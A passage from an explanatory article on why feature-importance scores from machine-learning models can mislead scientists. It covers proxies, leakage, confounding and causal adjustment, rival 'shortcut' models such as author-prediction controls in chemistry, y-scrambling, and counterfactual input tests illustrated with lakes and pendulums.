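| Source label | Laboratory 2 | The association disappears when the agency assigns samples to laboratories at random |

An effect is often an excellent predictor of its cause. In *Enhancing TSH-based congenital hypothyroidism screening using machine learning and resampling algorithms*, the hormone TSH dominates the SHAP plot so heavily that the other features seem to have no effect. The pituitary gland releases more TSH when the thyroid makes too little of its own hormone, so a high level is usually a result of hypothyroidism. That makes TSH useful for screening newborns, but lowering it would not repair the thyroid.

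Data leakage can be hard to spot from feature importance alone. *Artificial intelligence based multispecialty mortality prediction models for septic shock* reports a boosted-tree model whose top features include the length of the intensive-care stay until discharge. A hospital knows the full length of a stay only when it ends, which for some patients is when they die. If the model used the final length, its inputs included information about the outcome it was predicting. Checking this requires knowing when the hospital recorded each value, which a SHAP plot doesn't show.

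The observation listed in the table for proxies can also occur with a real cause. Farm runoff is a real cause, and it would lose importance in the same way when phosphorus is added to the data.

### How a real cause can score near zero

Farm runoff causes algal blooms by raising phosphorus levels. Once the model has the phosphorus reading, runoff data doesn't improve its predictions, so the importance of runoff, measured by refitting the model without it, can be zero. An official who concluded from this that farms don't matter would let the runoff continue to cause blooms.

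After using random forests to look for important variables in psychology research, Vowels tested the practice on simulated data. The simulation had 10,000 cases, an outcome Y and eight predictors, all linked by known linear equations. One predictor, X, strongly affects Y through an intermediate variable, D. Its correlation with Y is 0.92. Another predictor, H, is a consequence of Y and equals half of Y plus a little noise.

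With all eight predictors in the model, the random forest's impurity importance and SHAP values both ranked H, a consequence, far above the other seven. Every cause, including X, received a very low score.

Vowels then removed H. A linear regression now gave the largest coefficients to D and K, the direct causes of Y. The forest instead gave the highest importance scores to D and C, although C affects Y only through X. X still looked unimportant in both models. The regression gave X a large coefficient only after Vowels had also removed D. Even then, the forest's scores were hard to predict from the equations.

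This is one set of invented equations, and H is so close to a copy of Y that it would dominate almost any forest. But the order in which Vowels removed variables matters for real analyses too. Vowels knew the equations, and therefore knew to remove H and D. A researcher with real data would already need to know much of the causal structure to choose inputs that reveal X's effect.

### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

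A score of zero can therefore mean several things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort importance methods by asking what it would mean for a feature to have no importance at all. They define five main notions. A feature is irrelevant in the

- functional sense if changing it, with the other inputs fixed, never changes the model's prediction
- marginal sense if it is statistically independent of the outcome when considered alone
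- conditional sense if it is independent of the outcome once all the other features are known
- risk-based sense if the best model without it has the same expected loss as the best model with it, within a chosen family of models
- causal sense if P(outcome | do(feature = a)) is the same for every value a

Runoff is irrelevant in the conditional sense when phosphorus is in the table, but relevant in the marginal and causal senses. When temperature is unmeasured, bather counts are irrelevant only in the causal sense. If the loss is squared error, a feature that makes the outcome more variable without changing its average can be a cause and still be irrelevant in the risk-based sense.

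Interactions separate the notions too. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Either coin alone is independent of the outcome, so it is irrelevant in the marginal sense, but together the coins determine the outcome completely. The causal definition runs into the same difficulty. Turning over one coin changes the outcome every time, yet the outcome is still 1 in half of all cases, so the definition counts the coin as irrelevant. (In their simulations, Raskutti and colleagues nevertheless list features of this kind as causally relevant.)

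The common scores target different notions, and some target none clearly:

| Score | Notion it targets | What a zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Marginal | No straight-line association, though a curved one may remain |
| Mutual information | Marginal | No association of any kind |
| Refit importance | Risk-based | The best model in the family loses nothing without the feature |
| SAGE | Risk-based | Hard to interpret, since a redundant feature can score above zero |
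| Permutation importance | Functional, for one fitted model | The model gains no accuracy from the feature, though it may still use it |
| Impurity importance | Unclear | Depends on how the trees choose between similar features |
| Causal Shapley values | Causal, for the model's prediction | Interventions on the feature don't move the prediction, or their effects cancel |

Mutual information, in the second row, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The entry for permutation importance follows from how Raskutti and colleagues group the methods in their simulations. The column of random numbers, u, illustrates the limits of permutation importance because u scored zero on fresh cases even though the tree split on it about 180 times.

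Only causal Shapley values are designed to measure causal importance, and they require the researcher to supply the causal structure. Even then, they describe how interventions would change the model's prediction, which may differ from how the same interventions would change the outcome.

The definition of importance can change which molecules a biologist follows up. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve methods to 461 breast tumors, using 300 molecular measurements to distinguish two tumor types. The protein beta-catenin scored high on a method that tracks how sharply the model's prediction changes, but a test found no evidence of its conditional relevance. The forest's average prediction hardly changed with the level of one microRNA, yet that microRNA scored high on two methods that account for the other features. MinShap, which keeps only a feature's smallest contribution, gave all 300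 measurements a score of zero because most of them were strongly correlated with at least one other.

### When the data come from an experiment

Raskutti and colleagues also prove that the marginal and causal notions coincide when researchers assign the feature at random. If researchers toss a coin to decide which lakes receive runoff, nothing else can explain a difference in blooms between the two groups. The same correlation then supports a causal claim that it couldn't support in survey data. A score's meaning therefore depends on how researchers collected the data as well as on the formula.

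In the chemists' yield data, differences in average yield between additives were effects of the additives, because a robot ran every combination of ingredients. But the importance ranking compared descriptors such as the C3 shift, which the chemists did not vary separately from the rest of the molecule, so it does not show which descriptors affected yield.

Genetics has a similar problem, which Raskutti and colleagues use as their main scientific example. Researchers knock down one gene at a time in living cells and record how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They then train models to predict the response to each knockdown. People disagree about how to judge these models, partly because they mean different things by "relevance".

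Knocking down any gene may disturb a cell in much the same way. A model that has learned only this shared response can distinguish treated cells from untreated ones, but it makes the same prediction whichever gene was knocked down. In the paper's notation, A records whether a cell received any knockdown and G records which gene was knocked down. The model's predictions carry information about A but, among treated cells, none about G. Such a model would score well on a test that mainly rewards separating treated from untreated cells.

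Even if the model does respond to the particular gene, that gene may affect another only indirectly. Suppose knocking down gene g changes the activity of gene j. Because the researchers chose to knock down g, comparing treated cells with controls can measure a real effect. But that effect may pass entirely through other genes. Among cells in which all the other genes have the same activity, knocking down g may make no difference to j. In that case, g is relevant to j by the marginal measure but not by the measure of direct effects.

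In this example, Raskutti and colleagues reserve "causal" for the direct effect, which they consider closer to what drug developers need. This is narrower than their general definition, under which g causes j however many genes lie between them. An indirect effect might be enough for a drug developer if the intermediate steps work the same way in patients. Holding the other genes fixed can also introduce errors if something unmeasured affects both those genes and j.

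### Drawing the causal graph first

When an experiment is impossible, researchers can bring in causal knowledge from outside the dataset. They draw a graph with an arrow from each assumed cause to its effect, and use it to decide which other variables to adjust for.

To adjust for a variable is to compare cases that have the same value of it. Suppose half the lakes are warm. Blooms occur in 80% of warm lakes and 20% of cold ones, however many people swim. Beaches are busy at 80% of the warm lakes and 20% of the cold ones. A simple comparison finds blooms at 68% of the lakes with busy beaches and 32% of those with quiet ones. The graph has arrows from warmth to both swimming and blooms, so the researcher adjusts for warmth:

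P(bloom | do(busy)) = sum, over warm and cold, of P(bloom | busy, warmth) × P(warmth)

This gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The result for quiet beaches is also 0.5, so the 36-point gap disappears. The calculation works only if somebody measured the warmth and there is no other common cause.

The documentation for the SHAP software has a longer example. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effect of every feature. The three features with the highest SHAP importance were the discount offered, the advertising spend per customer, and the number of bugs the customer reported. The model was wrong about the effects of all three:

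| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts, fewer renewals | Small and positive |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None (encountering bugs has a negative effect) |

The graph explains each error. Customers who need the product more are more likely to renew and to report bugs. The sales team gives its largest discounts to customers who seem uninterested. Need affects all of these variables, but the company doesn't measure it. Advertising spend depends on how much a customer uses the product and how recently it was upgraded, and both affect renewal. The model relied heavily on advertising spend because that one column summarized several real causes.

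Checking the signs exposes two of the three errors, because it is implausible that bugs make customers loyal and it would be odd for a discount to drive people away. But it seems reasonable that advertising increases renewals, so a manager could have raised the advertising budget and learned of the mistake only when renewals failed to rise. A suspicious sign is a good reason to look for a confounder, but finding a plausible one is only weak evidence against confounding. The shape of an effect gives similar clues. For example, the step in the C3 plot led the chemists to look for a yes-or-no property.

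For advertising, the company had measured both common causes, so Dillon and colleagues could adjust for them. They used a method called double machine learning:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the other features.
2. Train another to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the part of renewal that remains unexplained is related to the unexplained part of advertising spend.

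Dillon and colleagues correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, the same method wrongly gave a large negative effect, because it could not adjust for customers' need for the product, which was not in the data. They conclude that a case like this requires an experiment or some other source of randomness, such as emailing a random group of customers to encourage them to try a feature.

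Adjusting for every available column can also mislead. Sales calls increase renewals partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. With both columns in the model, XGBoost attributed much of the effect to interactions and underestimated the effect of calls. Measuring the full effect requires leaving interactions out. When researchers can't tell whether a variable is a common cause or an intermediate step, Dillon and colleagues generally prefer to adjust for it, because adjusting for an intermediate step tends to hide a real effect, while failing to adjust for a common cause tends to produce a false one.

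Adjusting for a shared consequence of two variables can make them appear related when they are not. Suppose a council closes lake beaches only for blooms or sewage leaks, and the two are unrelated. Any lake with a closed beach and no leak must have had a bloom. Adjusting for closures would therefore make sewage leaks appear to prevent blooms.

### The asthma patients

In a well-known example of a misleading sign, a 1990s system for predicting which pneumonia patients would die learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a newer model found the same pattern.

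Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat at home, it would have sent asthma patients away from the care they needed to survive.

In this case, asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival, and the model had no column for the treatment. Unlike the discounts, this doesn't require a hidden common cause. As long as doctors kept sending asthma patients to intensive care, asthma predicted survival, and a test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. Caruana's team could see the problem because their newer model drew a separate curve for each feature, which doctors could inspect. A plain ranking would have listed asthma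 as a useful feature without showing whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### Does importance have a ground truth?

If equally respectable importance scores disagree, one might conclude that there is no correct answer. Takefuji (2025) makes this objection to a SHAP analysis by Maußner and colleagues in *Reevaluating feature importance in machine learning*. Researchers can compare a prediction with what happened, but datasets don't include true importances to compare the scores with. Takefuji recommends Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations instead, each with a p-value.

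Takefuji raised similar concerns about materials science in *Reassessing Machine Learning Techniques for Electrocatalyst Design* (2025). In *Response to Reassessing Machine Learning Techniques for Electrocatalyst Design*, the criticized researchers agreed that feature importance has no definitive ground truth, but argued that tests on synthetic data and comparisons with expert knowledge can still reduce mistakes.

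They conceded too much. Importance in general has no true value, but each particular kind does, once someone defines it. The error formula that Paillard and colleagues derived for refit importance would make no sense otherwise. A simulation by Burk and colleagues shows how there can be more than one right answer. The outcome is y = 2x1 + x3 + noise. The feature x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect, and x4 is irrelevant. If each feature has a variance of 1, one can work out what shuffling would do to the true formula and compare it with what happened in a trained random forest:

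| Rise in squared error after shuffling | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One trained forest | 6.67 | 0.15 | 1.82 | 0.00002 |

The forest relies slightly on x2, so 0.15 is a fair measurement of that forest, while the correct value for the process that generated the data is zero. They conflict only if a reader mistakes one for the other. The same is true of an example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), where permutation and refit importance partly contradict each other for a single forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals.

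Takefuji has also proposed judging a ranking by its stability. In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, Oka and Takefuji (2026) ranked 1,936 features by how well they predicted survival in 705 breast cancer patients. They then deleted the top feature and ranked the rest again. A method passed if the next 19 features kept exactly the same order. Random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of linear model failed. Spearman's correlation passed, and so did a method that ranks features by their variance.

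This test can't show which ranking is right. Spearman's correlation scores each feature separately, so deleting one column can't affect another's score. An alphabetical ranking would pass too. A forest's ranking sometimes should change, as when one of two duplicate features is removed and the next model relies on the other. Oka and Takefuji also report that the variance method gave the best predictions, with 88.6% accuracy, but 86.7% of the patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

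Rank correlations have a clear target, marginal association, and are a sensible way to measure it, but they don't help identify causes. In the table of lakes at the start of this section, Spearman's correlation is 0.8 whether the feature records farms, dead fish or laboratories.

The causal effect of a feature also has a true value. Runoff raises a lake's chance of a bloom by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%, while the fish and the laboratory have no effect. Takefuji's objection is strongest here, because survey data alone don't determine that value.

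## Could a model without the mechanism do as well?

Survey data can show whether a forest's accuracy is evidence that phosphorus causes algal blooms, though they can't prove causation on their own. Suppose the ecologists' forest is right for 90% of new lakes, and they present this as a sign that it has learned how phosphorus feeds algae. A skeptic then trains a second forest on the same lakes, using only the name of the laboratory and the sampling date, and it is also right for 90% of new lakes. The ecologists may still be correct about phosphorus, but they can't cite the 90% as support, because a model can reach that accuracy without phosphorus data.

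The second forest is a rival model, trained without the information that the proposed mechanism needs. Bayes' rule shows how much the comparison matters:

odds of mechanism over shortcut, after training = odds before × P(this accuracy | model learned the mechanism) / P(this accuracy | model learned the shortcut)

If a rival model that has only the shortcut also reaches 90% accuracy, that result is about equally likely under either explanation, and the odds don't change. An ecologist who thought the mechanism three times as likely as the shortcut should still think so. If the rival reaches only 60%, the shortcut can't easily explain 90% accuracy, and the odds in favor of the mechanism rise sharply. But this comparison only counts against the shortcut that the skeptic tested, and there may be others.

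### Three adversarial controls

Chuang and Keiser, whose random labels predicted reaction yields almost as well as chemical descriptors, made the general case in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (2018). They want researchers to design controls for their models as carefully as they do for laboratory experiments. Keiser (2019), in *the logic of exclusions*, connects the idea to John Platt's 1964 recipe for science: think of several hypotheses, run an experiment that will exclude at least one, and repeat. Keiser lists three controls, each with a question. They can exclude different explanations of a model's accuracy:

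| Control | Keiser's question | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the black box | Does the model make scientific sense? | The model relies on an input that could not matter |
| Multiple models | Is a confounding variable driving the prediction? | One particular confounder is enough to produce the accuracy |
| Straw model | Does it break when you remove what matters? | The model would do as well without its meaningful features |

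Inspecting the model's internals is the least reliable of these controls, because it depends on what the researcher finds plausible. Doctors spotted the false asthma pattern this way, but a manager would have accepted the equally false advertising pattern. The other two controls compare scores instead.

The random-feature control is a straw model that tests whether a model could succeed just by recognizing items from its training data. It is useful only when items recur, as the additives did in the reaction data. If each lake appears only once, a random label carries no information about a new lake, and the straw model will do no better than chance. The ecologists' forest would then easily outperform it, even if the forest relied entirely on the Laboratory 2 column. To test for that shortcut, the ecologists need a source-only model, which receives information about where the data came from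 but not about the lakes themselves.

### What scrambling the outcomes can exclude

Many researchers run a different control, which chemists call y-scrambling or Y-randomization. They shuffle the outcomes among the cases, train the model again, and record its score. After repeating this many times, they calculate

p = (1 + number of scrambled runs that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of scrambled runs)

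With 99 scrambled runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The review *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) gives an example in which a model with a full set of features clearly beats the scrambled versions (p < 0.01), but a model with only the volume of the crystal's repeating unit doesn't.

Scrambling the outcomes tests whether the features have any relationship with the outcome. It is good at exposing accidental fits, including some that a test set doesn't reveal. Suppose a team picks the 20 genes that correlate best with survival in all its patients, and only then divides the patients into training and test sets. The team used the test patients to choose the genes, so the test score will be too high. If the team scrambles the outcomes and repeats every step, including the choice of genes, the score will still be above chance, which reveals the mistake.

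A model that relies on a shortcut can easily pass this control. In the survey where one feature predicted 90% of blooms, scrambling the bloom labels would reduce the accuracy to about 50% whether the feature recorded farms, dead fish or laboratories. The drop shows only that the feature is associated with blooms.

*KANEL* (2026), which uses an ensemble of models to search for promising drug molecules, applied the control to check for chance correlations and data leakage. When the team corrupted half the labels, the AUROC (here the probability of ranking a random active molecule above a random inactive one) fell from 0.91–0.93 to 0.67–0.71, depending on the descriptors. This drop is good evidence against chance correlations but much weaker evidence against leakage, because a leaked answer also stops predicting once somebody scrambles the outcomes. For example, a column recording how many days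 a bloom warning stayed up would produce the same drop.

For a claim about a mechanism, a real pattern with the wrong explanation is usually a more serious worry than chance, and testing for it requires a rival model without the mechanism. The review of porous materials repeats the claim that scrambling is probably the most powerful way to validate models that predict a molecule's activity from its structure. That may be true if the worry is chance.

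### Predicting a drug's activity from its author

Many models for drug discovery train on ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects on proteins. Much of it comes from published papers. Research groups have habits, returning to the same ring systems and the same proteins for years, and an experienced chemist can sometimes tell whose molecule it is by looking at it. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, asked whether a model could do this too, and whether it could then predict activity from the answer. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioners.)

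The researchers began with 1,815 authors, each with more than 600 molecules and more than 30 papers. They trained boosted trees to predict a molecule's author from its fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which small fragments it contains. To make this harder, they kept molecules with the same core structure on the same side of the train-test split.

The model's first guess was right for 27% of the test molecules, and one of its first five was right for 60%. A baseline that used only how often each author appears was right for 0.15% with five guesses. For both, a guess counted if it matched any author of the paper, which makes the task somewhat easier. Some authors were nearly impossible to recognize, but the model named Carrie Haskell-Luevano first for 75.5% of her test molecules. Her papers describe large-ring molecules that are rare elsewhere in the database.

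For the second stage, Blevins and Quigley discarded the fingerprint and kept only the 1,815 author probabilities for each molecule. They trained new boosted trees on these probabilities, plus a code identifying the protein, to predict whether the molecule was active against that protein. The table shows averages over five splits. Average precision is higher when a model ranks active molecules nearer the top of its list. Random guessing scores 0.249, because about a quarter of the molecule-protein pairs were active.

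| Inputs | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| All three: author probabilities, fingerprint, protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The author model and the fingerprint model have almost the same AUROC. They differ by 0.004, while the standard deviation between splits is about 0.065. In average precision, the author model's improvement over guessing is 83% of the fingerprint model's. The protein code alone can't account for much of the author model's performance, since a model that combines it with molecular weight barely beats chance.

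Both models are weak, though. An AUROC of 0.656 means that the fingerprint model ranks a random inactive molecule above a random active one about a third of the time. Blevins and Quigley chose a simple model to see how well a shortcut could do, so the tie doesn't show that author probabilities could match the best models in the field.

A more serious limit is that the author probabilities come from the molecule's structure. Blevins and Quigley checked how much structural information the probabilities retained by trying to reconstruct individual fingerprint entries from them alone. For the typical entry, even a simple linear model reached an AUROC of about 0.9. They think this suggests that published molecules fall into such distinct styles that a molecule's likely authors largely determine its fingerprint. It also means the rival model still had much of the information it was supposed to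 do without.

Suppose phosphorus causes the blooms in the lakes, and Laboratory 2 happens to serve the district with the most phosphorus. A skeptic trains a model to predict the laboratory from phosphorus, and its probability for Laboratory 2 rises steadily as phosphorus rises. The skeptic then predicts blooms from that probability alone. A tree uses only the order of a feature's values, and this probability puts the lakes in the same order as phosphorus does. The skeptic's bloom model will therefore match the original almost exactly, but because it still uses the phosphorus information, its success is not evidence about the role of laboratories.

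The last row of the table doesn't resolve this. Adding author probabilities to the fingerprint hardly changes the scores, but one would expect that whatever the role of style, because the probabilities are calculated from a fingerprint of the same molecule. Blevins and Quigley, however, take the small change as a sign that much of the predictive signal lies in style and the choice of protein.

Two changes would make the test stricter. The first replaces the author probabilities with 1,815 arbitrary summaries of the fingerprint, unrelated to authorship. If those predict activity equally well, authorship isn't what made the rival succeed. The second uses the authors named on the paper instead of probabilities. The rival then has to give the same prediction for all of a team's molecules against one protein, so it can't use structural differences among them. Blevins and Quigley recommend baselines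 of roughly this kind, with only the source, or only the source and the protein, as inputs.

### Authors, journals and years in materials data

In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) applied the same idea to five datasets compiled from the materials literature. For each, Jablonka trained boosted trees to predict a property from chemical descriptors. A second model used the same descriptors to predict the source paper's authors, journal and publication year. The rival then predicted the property from the second model's output. Two of the datasets describe metal–organic frameworks (MOFs), which are porous crystals made of metal atoms and organic linkers.

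| Property to predict | Entries | Result for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a MOF is in the top 10% for heat resistance | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 with descriptors |
| Whether a MOF survives removal of its solvent | 2,179 | Accuracy 0.655, above the baseline but below the model with descriptors |
| Whether a perovskite solar cell is in the top 10% for efficiency | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 with descriptors |
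| Color of light from molecules for OLED screens | 2,119 | Error between those of the baseline and the model with descriptors |
| Battery capacity | 33,701 | No better than always predicting the average |

A publication date can help predict a solar cell's efficiency because later cells tend to be better. Researchers have been improving perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells, for years, and a case study by FAIRmat, a German research-data consortium, describes how their compositions have changed over that time. A composition therefore roughly indicates when it was published.

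Jablonka's rival models have the same flaw as the author model for drugs, since their inputs also come from the chemical descriptors. For the OLED molecules, however, Jablonka also tried the papers' actual bibliographic details, and the rival model did about as well as with the predicted ones. Chemical information hidden in the predicted details is therefore probably not the main reason the model did well on these molecules.

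The battery result shows that this kind of rival doesn't always succeed. Jablonka concludes that shortcuts of this type depend on the dataset and are not inevitable. But there are two possible explanations for the failure. Authorship may be a poor predictor of battery capacity, or the rival may have failed because the second model was too poor at identifying authors. Jablonka calls its author predictions mediocre. Testing a rival that uses the real names would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does that, the result is only weak evidence that the battery data are free of this shortcut.

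### When one answer is right 90% of the time

In the solar-cell task, a model can reach an accuracy of 0.90 without using any information, by always predicting that a cell is not in the top 10%. The solar-cell result is therefore less impressive than it looks, although it looks like the most striking of the five because the model without direct access to the composition matched the model that had it.

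Neither 0.900 nor 0.899 improves on that. Judged by accuracy alone, the model with descriptors hasn't shown that it can recognize a good solar cell, so there is no success for the rival to explain. It is also possible that one or both models are useful and accuracy fails to show it. Here are three ways to look for the best 100 materials among 1,000:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the best 100 found | Share of its "yes" answers that are right |
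|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 0.90 | 0% | (none given) |
| Answer "yes" to a random 100 | 0.82 | 10% | 10% |
| Answer "yes" to 100, of which 50 are right | 0.90 | 50% | 50% |

Half of the materials the last method recommends are among the best, so it would save a laboratory a great deal of work. But it makes 100 errors, 50 false positives and 50 false negatives, and a model that always answers "no" also makes 100. Both therefore have an accuracy of 0.90, even though the second model is useless for finding good materials.

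Jablonka's baseline for these tasks corresponds to the second method. It guesses at random in the same proportions as the training data, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A rival with an accuracy of 0.90 appears to have learned a lot compared with this baseline, even though always answering "no" would also score 0.90.

The same correction changes the result for heat-resistant MOFs. The rival achieves only about one twenty-third of the improvement that the model with descriptors makes over always answering "no", although their accuracies are close (0.901 and 0.923). Out of 1,000 materials, always answering "no" gets about 100 wrong, the rival gets 99 wrong, and the model with descriptors gets 77 wrong.

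Jablonka also compared the models on other metrics and reports that the choice matters. For heat resistance, the effect shrinks or disappears on some metrics, or when the models predict the temperature itself. The solar-cell comparison also changes with the metric. The result for solvent removal is more robust, because the rival beats the simple baselines on every metric Jablonka tried and comes close to the model with descriptors on some, including precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right). Jablonka calls the effect strong in some of the top-10% tasks and moderate for solvent removal and OLED color. The moderate results are the better evidence, because the rival clearly learned something in those cases.

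Testing the metric before comparing models is a good way to avoid this problem. Slides from a workshop at EMBL (2025), a European biology laboratory, describe such a proposal from Miller and colleagues, who study models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes. They recommend metrics that clearly separate a positive control, which should score well, from a negative control, which should score badly. One such metric is a squared error that gives more weight to the genes whose activity changes. On metrics like this, Miller and colleagues find that deep-learning models do outperform uninformative baselines. A poor metric can therefore make a rival look as good as a model that has learned more. For the solar cells, always answering "no" would be a natural negative control, and it would score nine-tenths of the maximum on accuracy.

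### What a successful rival proves

If a fair comparison model without the mechanism ties with the original model on a good metric, then a model doesn't need the mechanism to predict well on that test. The tie doesn't show how the original model made its predictions, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

*Training computers to think more like scientists*, an article from the University of California, San Francisco, blurs this distinction. It compares the model of reaction yields to a program that distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Testers showed that program a dog in the snow and it answered "wolf", which revealed what it was relying on. The random-number control tested a second model, so it couldn't show what the original one relied on. In the same article, Keiser correctly concludes that chemical features may still matter to the reactions,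 but that the study failed to prove it.

Researchers can get a clue about the original model by comparing its mistakes with the rival's. Suppose both are right for 90% of lakes. If their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them is wrong for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of lakes. Frequent disagreement would mean the original uses something the rival lacks, even though their scores are the same. If they nearly always make the same mistakes, the original may be using the shortcut, though some lakes may be hard for any model to predict.

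A model that uses only the source can also do well because the source is correlated with the mechanism. If Laboratory 2 serves the farming district, its name predicts blooms because the farms release phosphorus. If the two models then performed equally well, the ecologists' claim could still be true, but they would need other evidence for it.

When a rival model does worse, the conclusion is also narrow. If a forest with phosphorus beats one that has only laboratory names, the names can't account for all of the first forest's accuracy. The extra accuracy could come from phosphorus or from another shortcut, such as the time of day the team took its samples.

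### Choosing a rival for a new dataset

The choice of comparison model should start from the claim being tested. If a team says its model has learned how a drug fits into a protein, the obvious comparison is a model that receives data on the drug but not the protein. If the claim is that phosphorus readings can be used to predict which lakes will have algal blooms, the comparison model should receive everything the ecologists could have known without measuring phosphorus or a proxy for it.

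How the data were collected usually suggests what to include in the rival model. In the lake survey, somebody decided which lakes to visit, when to go, and where to send each bottle. Each decision could be related to blooms, so the rival model should receive the laboratory, date, sampling team and district. It should use recorded values, because predicted values can carry the lake measurements back in. This is possible only if the people who compile datasets keep such records, as Blevins and Quigley recommend. If the same lakes or molecules recur, a random-feature control should be included too.

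A simple baseline without machine learning is also worth including. In the reaction data, the average yield of otherwise identical reactions was hard to beat as a prediction for a new additive. For a yes-or-no outcome, the baseline can always predict the more common answer.

For a fair comparison, both models need the same algorithm, the same splits and similar tuning. If a team spends a month tuning its own model and runs the rival once on default settings, its own model will probably win, but that will be weak evidence that the mechanism helps. The team should also compare the models split by split, because some splits are harder than others. If scores vary by 0.06 between splits but one model is ahead by 0.02 on every split, the difference is probably real, but it would be hard to see from two separate averages with wide error bars.

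People are not always good at thinking of rivals to their own models. Keiser suggested that laboratories set up a "red team" to attack their models, and Jablonka thinks AI agents could propose and test many competing explanations. Someone still has to decide which explanations are serious, since any model would look good against a long list of weak ones.

If a source-only model ties with the forest, the ecologists can compare the two within each source. Suppose 90% of Laboratory 2's lakes bloom and 10% of Laboratory 1's do. The source-only model makes the same prediction for every lake from the same laboratory, a bloom for Laboratory 2 and no bloom for Laboratory 1, so it is right for 90% of the lakes in each group. If a forest with phosphorus readings is right for 97% of the lakes in each group, the readings carry information about blooms that the laboratory's name doesn't. If the forest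 is also right for only 90%, the ecologists have no reason from this dataset to prefer phosphorus to the laboratory's name.

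## Testing a model with changed inputs and unseen conditions

When two models tie on every lake in the survey, the ecologists can compare them on cases the survey doesn't contain. They can lower the phosphorus reading in a lake's record and rerun each model to see whether the predicted risk falls. They can also check each model's predictions against what happens in lakes where conditions have changed since the survey.

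### Changing one input

A test with counterfactual inputs has four steps:

1. Choose a feature whose effect somebody has already worked out from theory, a simulation or an experiment.
2. Take a real case and change that feature to other values that could plausibly occur.
3. Hold every other feature fixed and run the unchanged model on each altered case.
4. Compare the change in the prediction with the known effect.

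Plotting the predictions for one case gives a curve that Hooker and Mentch call an individual conditional expectation plot. The average of these curves over all cases is the partial dependence plot, which the chemists drew for the C3 shift. The separate curves are useful too, because the average can hide opposite effects. If extra phosphorus raised the predicted risk by 30 points in warm lakes and lowered it by 30 in cold ones, the average over equal numbers of each would be flat, as if phosphorus had no effect on the predictions.

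The change also has to be large enough to move a feature across one of the tree's thresholds, because the prediction stays the same until then. In the lake tree, lowering Lake H's phosphorus from 60 to 30 has no effect, while lowering it to 20 changes the prediction from bloom to no bloom. Raskutti and colleagues include a definition of irrelevance based on the slope of the prediction at a single point. By that definition, almost every feature of a tree is irrelevant almost everywhere, so it is safer to try values across the whole plausible range.

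Lowering Lake H's bather count from 55 to 5 also removes the predicted bloom. This shows that the tree relies on bathers, but not whether it should. An ecologist who thinks swimmers have no effect on algae will call the response a mistake, while one who suspects that swimmers stir up nutrients from the lake bed could call it a success. Settling this requires evidence from outside the model, such as data from a summer with the beach closed. In the terms of Raskutti and colleagues, the test shows that bathers are relevant in the functional sense but leaves open whether they are relevant in the causal sense.

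Holding the other features fixed can also make it hard to compare predictions fairly. Suppose the table has columns for farm runoff and phosphorus. Switching runoff off while keeping phosphorus high may leave the prediction unchanged, and this can be correct, because runoff acts through phosphorus. But if a town closes its farm drains, phosphorus will fall too. To predict the policy's effect, the ecologists have to lower the phosphorus values by as much as closing the drains would.

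### A light bob on a long string

A pendulum is a good test case because physics supplies the right answer. For small swings, the period is

period = 2π × √(length / g)

where g is 9.81 m/s². The mass of the bob does not appear in the formula.

Suppose students measure a few hundred pendulums from 0.25 to 1 m long, with periods from 1.00 to 2.01 seconds. The mass of each bob is proportional to the length of its string, from 100 g on the shortest to 400 g on the longest. Sorting the pendulums by mass then gives the same order as sorting them by length, so every split on length has an equally good split on mass. A forest that uses only mass will predict the periods of new pendulums built the same way just as well as one that uses only length.

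To separate the two forests, the students change the mass and hold the length fixed:

| Pendulum | Period by the formula | Forest using only length | Forest using only mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, 400 g | 2.01 s | about 2.01 s | about 2.01 s |
| 1 m, 100 g | 2.01 s | about 2.01 s | about 1.00 s |
| 0.25 m, 400 g | 1.00 s | about 1.00 s | about 2.01 s |
| 4 m, 400 g | 4.01 s | about 2.01 s | about 2.01 s |

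In the second row, the prediction halves when the period should stay the same, which shows that the model uses mass as a proxy. A forest in which half the trees use length and half use mass would predict about 1.50 seconds, which is wrong for any pendulum 1 m long.

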